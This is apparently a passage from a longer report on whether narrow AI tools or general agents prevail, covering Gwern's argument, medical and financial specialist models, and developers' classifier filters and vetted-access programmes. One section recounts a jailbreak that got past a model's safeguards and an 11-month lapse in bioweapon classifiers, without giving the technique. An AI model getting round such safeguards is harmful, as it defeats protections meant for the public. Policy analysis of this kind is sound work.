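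### Gwern's argument about tools and agents

Gwern gives two reasons why AI systems that only advise people will lose to systems that act. One is speed. When a person has to approve each decision, the person's share of the time limits how much a faster program can help. If the person takes a fraction h of the time and the program becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

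$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

With h = 0.5, making the program ten times as fast makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast, and no program, however fast, can more than double the speed of the process. The person now accounts for 91% of the remaining time, so the company gains more than before by removing the person. Gwern gives the example of chess teams that pair people with programs. The human partners were useful at first, but from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

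Gwern's other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to try next. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern also argues that, with enough data, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always behave like a tool by answering questions and doing nothing else.

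None of this proves that narrow systems lose to general ones. AlphaGo was a narrow agent, and self-play made it better at Go without making it more general. The argument about speed applies only partly to narrow models, because passing a result from one program to another takes far less time than waiting for a person. The proof has a counterpart for general models, since a general model could in principle do anything a narrow one can. But that counterpart ignores the cost of running general models, which is often why people want narrow ones.

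One reply to Gwern is that autonomy comes in degrees. A program that picks its own training examples has no freedom to act in the outside world, and high-frequency trading programs act very independently but can take only a few kinds of action. Competition may therefore reward autonomy in particular tasks without rewarding agents that can take any kind of action. Another reply is that large models get most of their intelligence from predicting fixed datasets, so the part that acts can be a fairly thin layer on top. The language-model agents of 2026 fit this description quite well, but they are still agents.

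Gwern cites Drexler for the opposing view that narrow tools would win economically despite the advantages of agents. The essay *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* accepts that people will turn tools into agents, but does not treat this as an objection to researching tools. Anyone who had built a safe general agent could probably build an unsafe one by the same methods, so nearly every safety proposal faces the same danger.

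Gwern was right that companies would build more agentic AI systems. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI laboratories are doing this because users want it and it makes business sense. Gwern allows that regulation, or fear of rare disasters such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones, could slow the change.

### Early specialists in finance and medicine

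The financial data company Bloomberg trained *BloombergGPT* (2023), a language model with about 50 billion parameters. Roughly half of its training text was financial and half was general, so it was a specialist but not a narrow model. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that BloombergGPT was far better than general models at judging whether financial text was positive or negative. But BLOOM, a general model about 3.5 times its size, was slightly better at finding the names of people and companies in financial documents. The survey also reports that BloombergGPT beat models of similar size on general tests and lost to much larger ones.

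Financial data therefore helped more than extra size on one task and less on another. Any advantage from the data was unlikely to last, because general models were growing quickly. The comparison did not include GPT-4, which OpenAI released in the same month.

The medical comparison did include it. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4 against Med-PaLM 2, a Google model fine-tuned for medicine. They did not change GPT-4's parameters. Instead, they put similar solved questions into the prompt, had the model write out its reasoning, and asked each question several times with the answer options in a different order. The most common answer counted. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 90.2% and Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5%, so the share of wrong answers fell by

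$$\frac{13.5 - 9.8}{13.5} \approx 27\%$$

Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and answering exam questions is very different from treating patients. Med-PaLM 2 was also a general model before its medical training, so the experiment compared two ways of specialising a general model. The cheaper and more easily reversed way performed better. A hospital that specialises a model through prompts can switch to a better general model as soon as one is available, whereas a company that fine-tunes its own has to repeat the fine-tuning.

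### General models and specialists in 2026

General models have since done work that once seemed to need specialised systems. In 2024 Google DeepMind used programs built for mathematics to reach silver-medal standard in a competition for school pupils. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's general model, Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A narrow program was still essential, since people trusted the proof largely because a program much simpler than Claude could check it. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

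Language models can also control robots to some extent. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the AI testing company Artificial Analysis gave language models ten tasks to perform with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. A factory could not accept that failure rate, but general models are improving quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a different robot simulation, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, though Anthropic ran that test itself.

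Narrow systems are still valuable in medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

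Drug discovery has produced a less certain success. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (Insilico Medicine, September 2026) announced the start of a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that the company found with AI. The trial could still fail, and even if it goes well, its lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years.

Medicine may suit narrow systems for reasons mostly unrelated to their capability. Hospitals hold images that the makers of general models cannot simply download, and it eventually becomes fairly clear whether the patient in each image had cancer. Doctors also want evidence about one product used for one purpose. A large trial takes years, during which a general model might go through a dozen versions, so a stable narrow system is much easier to test. General models may take over some of this work, but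 a hospital would need another trial to find out whether the replacement was as good.

### Specialists inside general agents

Narrow models can also make money as parts of an agent. Suppose a job takes 100 calls to a general model at $1 each, and 80 of them are routine, such as copying dates from invoices. If a small specialist can do the routine calls for 5 cents each, the job costs $20 + 80 × $0.05 = $24 instead of $100. Even if the specialist fails on a tenth of its calls and the general model has to repeat them, the cost rises only to $32.

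This is a good argument for small models but a weaker one for narrow models. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis scored Meta's general model Muse Wonder at 44 on its index of overall ability and the cheaper general model Muse Ember at 36. Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task. A narrow model for invoices therefore has to compete with cheap general models as well as expensive ones, and a company that uses a cheap general model does not have to train a separate model for each routine job.

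Specialised models face less of this competition when they do something language models do badly. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 did the work of a protein designer by choosing where a new protein should attach, running specialised design programs and recovering when they failed. It produced strong candidates for 9 of 14 targets. Mythos 5 also designed and trained a small model that recognises cells with the same role in different animals. According to Anthropic, the small model outperformed one published in *Science* that was 100 times as large.

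General models may increase the number of narrow models in use, because they can operate narrow models and make them cheaper to build. This does little for the safety strategy, because a general model still chooses the targets and combines the results.

### Filters and vetted access instead of splitting

The leading developers have responded to dangerous capabilities mainly by controlling access to them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company's two most capable products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want the fuller abilities of Mythos have to apply.

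The safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, requests that the classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Security companies could get a version without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic planned a version for biologists that lifted the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones. These capability profiles are much like those GRAM produces with modules, except that every version has the same knowledge in its parameters.

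Most customers lose little under this arrangement. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered the classifiers. On one test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The few customers who are affected can lose a lot. In a notice about support for scientists, Anthropic said that Fable would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development. Researchers in biology and chemistry would therefore have to use the weaker Opus models until the company set up an access programme.

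Anthropic now has a Life Sciences Verification Program and a Cyber Verification Program. The second has three tiers of access, where it previously had one. Anthropic earlier said that it vetted users exempt from its classifiers by checking whether an organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and had good information security. It also keeps the prompts and answers of Mythos customers for 30 days by default, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

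OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had added two tiers, Blue and Red, along with a model for authorised security research. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a successor trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. Only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). OpenAI made this specialist model by strengthening a dangerous capability rather than by leaving other capabilities out. Its name suggests that it is a version of the company's general model.

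These programmes withhold capabilities without removing them, and events in 2026 showed how that can fail. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly any request. Yet a jailbreak soon led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that both models returned in July with a classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Classifiers also give no protection when they are off, whereas a model that had never learned dangerous biology would not depend on them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) described an 11-month gap in which Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were not running on 133 million exchanges with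 contractors.

Weak filters can also delay sales. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model, mainly to improve security and alignment. He called this delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic had already held back Mythos for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

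Such delays give companies a commercial reason to remove capabilities, especially in dangerous subjects that few customers need. A developer that removed virology from its public model could release the model without waiting for a better virology filter, and most customers would never notice the gap. Removing cybersecurity works less well because it is hard to separate from the programming skill that customers want.

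### Laws that could change the incentives

Few of the laws now in force treat narrow and general models differently, and none limits how general a model can be.

| Measure | Effect on developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Must document models and, for the most powerful, assess and reduce serious risks | Duties in force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
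| California's SB 53 | Large developers of general models must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| US negligence law | Must pay for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care | In force |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Must pay for certain harms from defective software, even without negligence | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
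| Amodei's proposed US legislation | Would require testing, outside evaluators and limits on the pace of development | Proposal |
| Aguirre's limits on AI | Would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Proposal |

The EU AI Act gives developers a modest reason to build narrow models. In guidelines published in 2025, the European Commission excluded models that do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, from the Act's general-purpose category, even if training them took a lot of computing power. However, the paperwork and tests that the developer of a narrow model avoids cost little compared with training a leading model. A general model that lacks knowledge of virology still counts as general-purpose, so its developer has the same basic duties, although the missing knowledge might make the risk assessment easier to pass.

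Liability could reward the removal of a dangerous capability more directly. American courts sometimes judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution, B, with the harm it would be expected to prevent. A developer is careless if it skips a precaution for which

$$B < P \times L$$

where L is the size of the loss and P is how much the precaution would reduce its probability. Filtering in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the computation for training, which would be at most $3 million on a $300 million training run. If it lowered the chance of a $20 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points, the expected benefit would be $10 million, and a careful company would pay for the filter. These figures are invented, and in practice nobody knows P. The threat also weakens once the damage exceeds what a company could pay.

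Liability could even encourage companies to split capabilities for bad reasons. If an attacker combines narrow models from five companies, each company can argue that its own model was harmless, and a court may struggle to divide the blame. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that courts should apportion responsibility by fault, and that liability alone is not enough to make AI safe. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, agrees that liability is not enough because the incentives "do not line up".

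Amodei wants new laws in addition to liability. In June 2026 he proposed mandatory tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. None of these measures would restrict how many subjects a model can learn. But if a company had to pass a test for biological weapons risk before every release, leaving dangerous biology out of its models could become the quickest way to pass.

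Until such laws exist, Amodei relies partly on a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to keep its models among the most capable to have this influence, which pushes its rivals to build more capable models too.

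Aguirre's proposal would favour narrow models the most, because it would take the strongest general ones off the market. It would also need the most agreement between governments, because a country that enforced it alone would give up products its rivals could still sell. Amodei rejects even a pause in development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.
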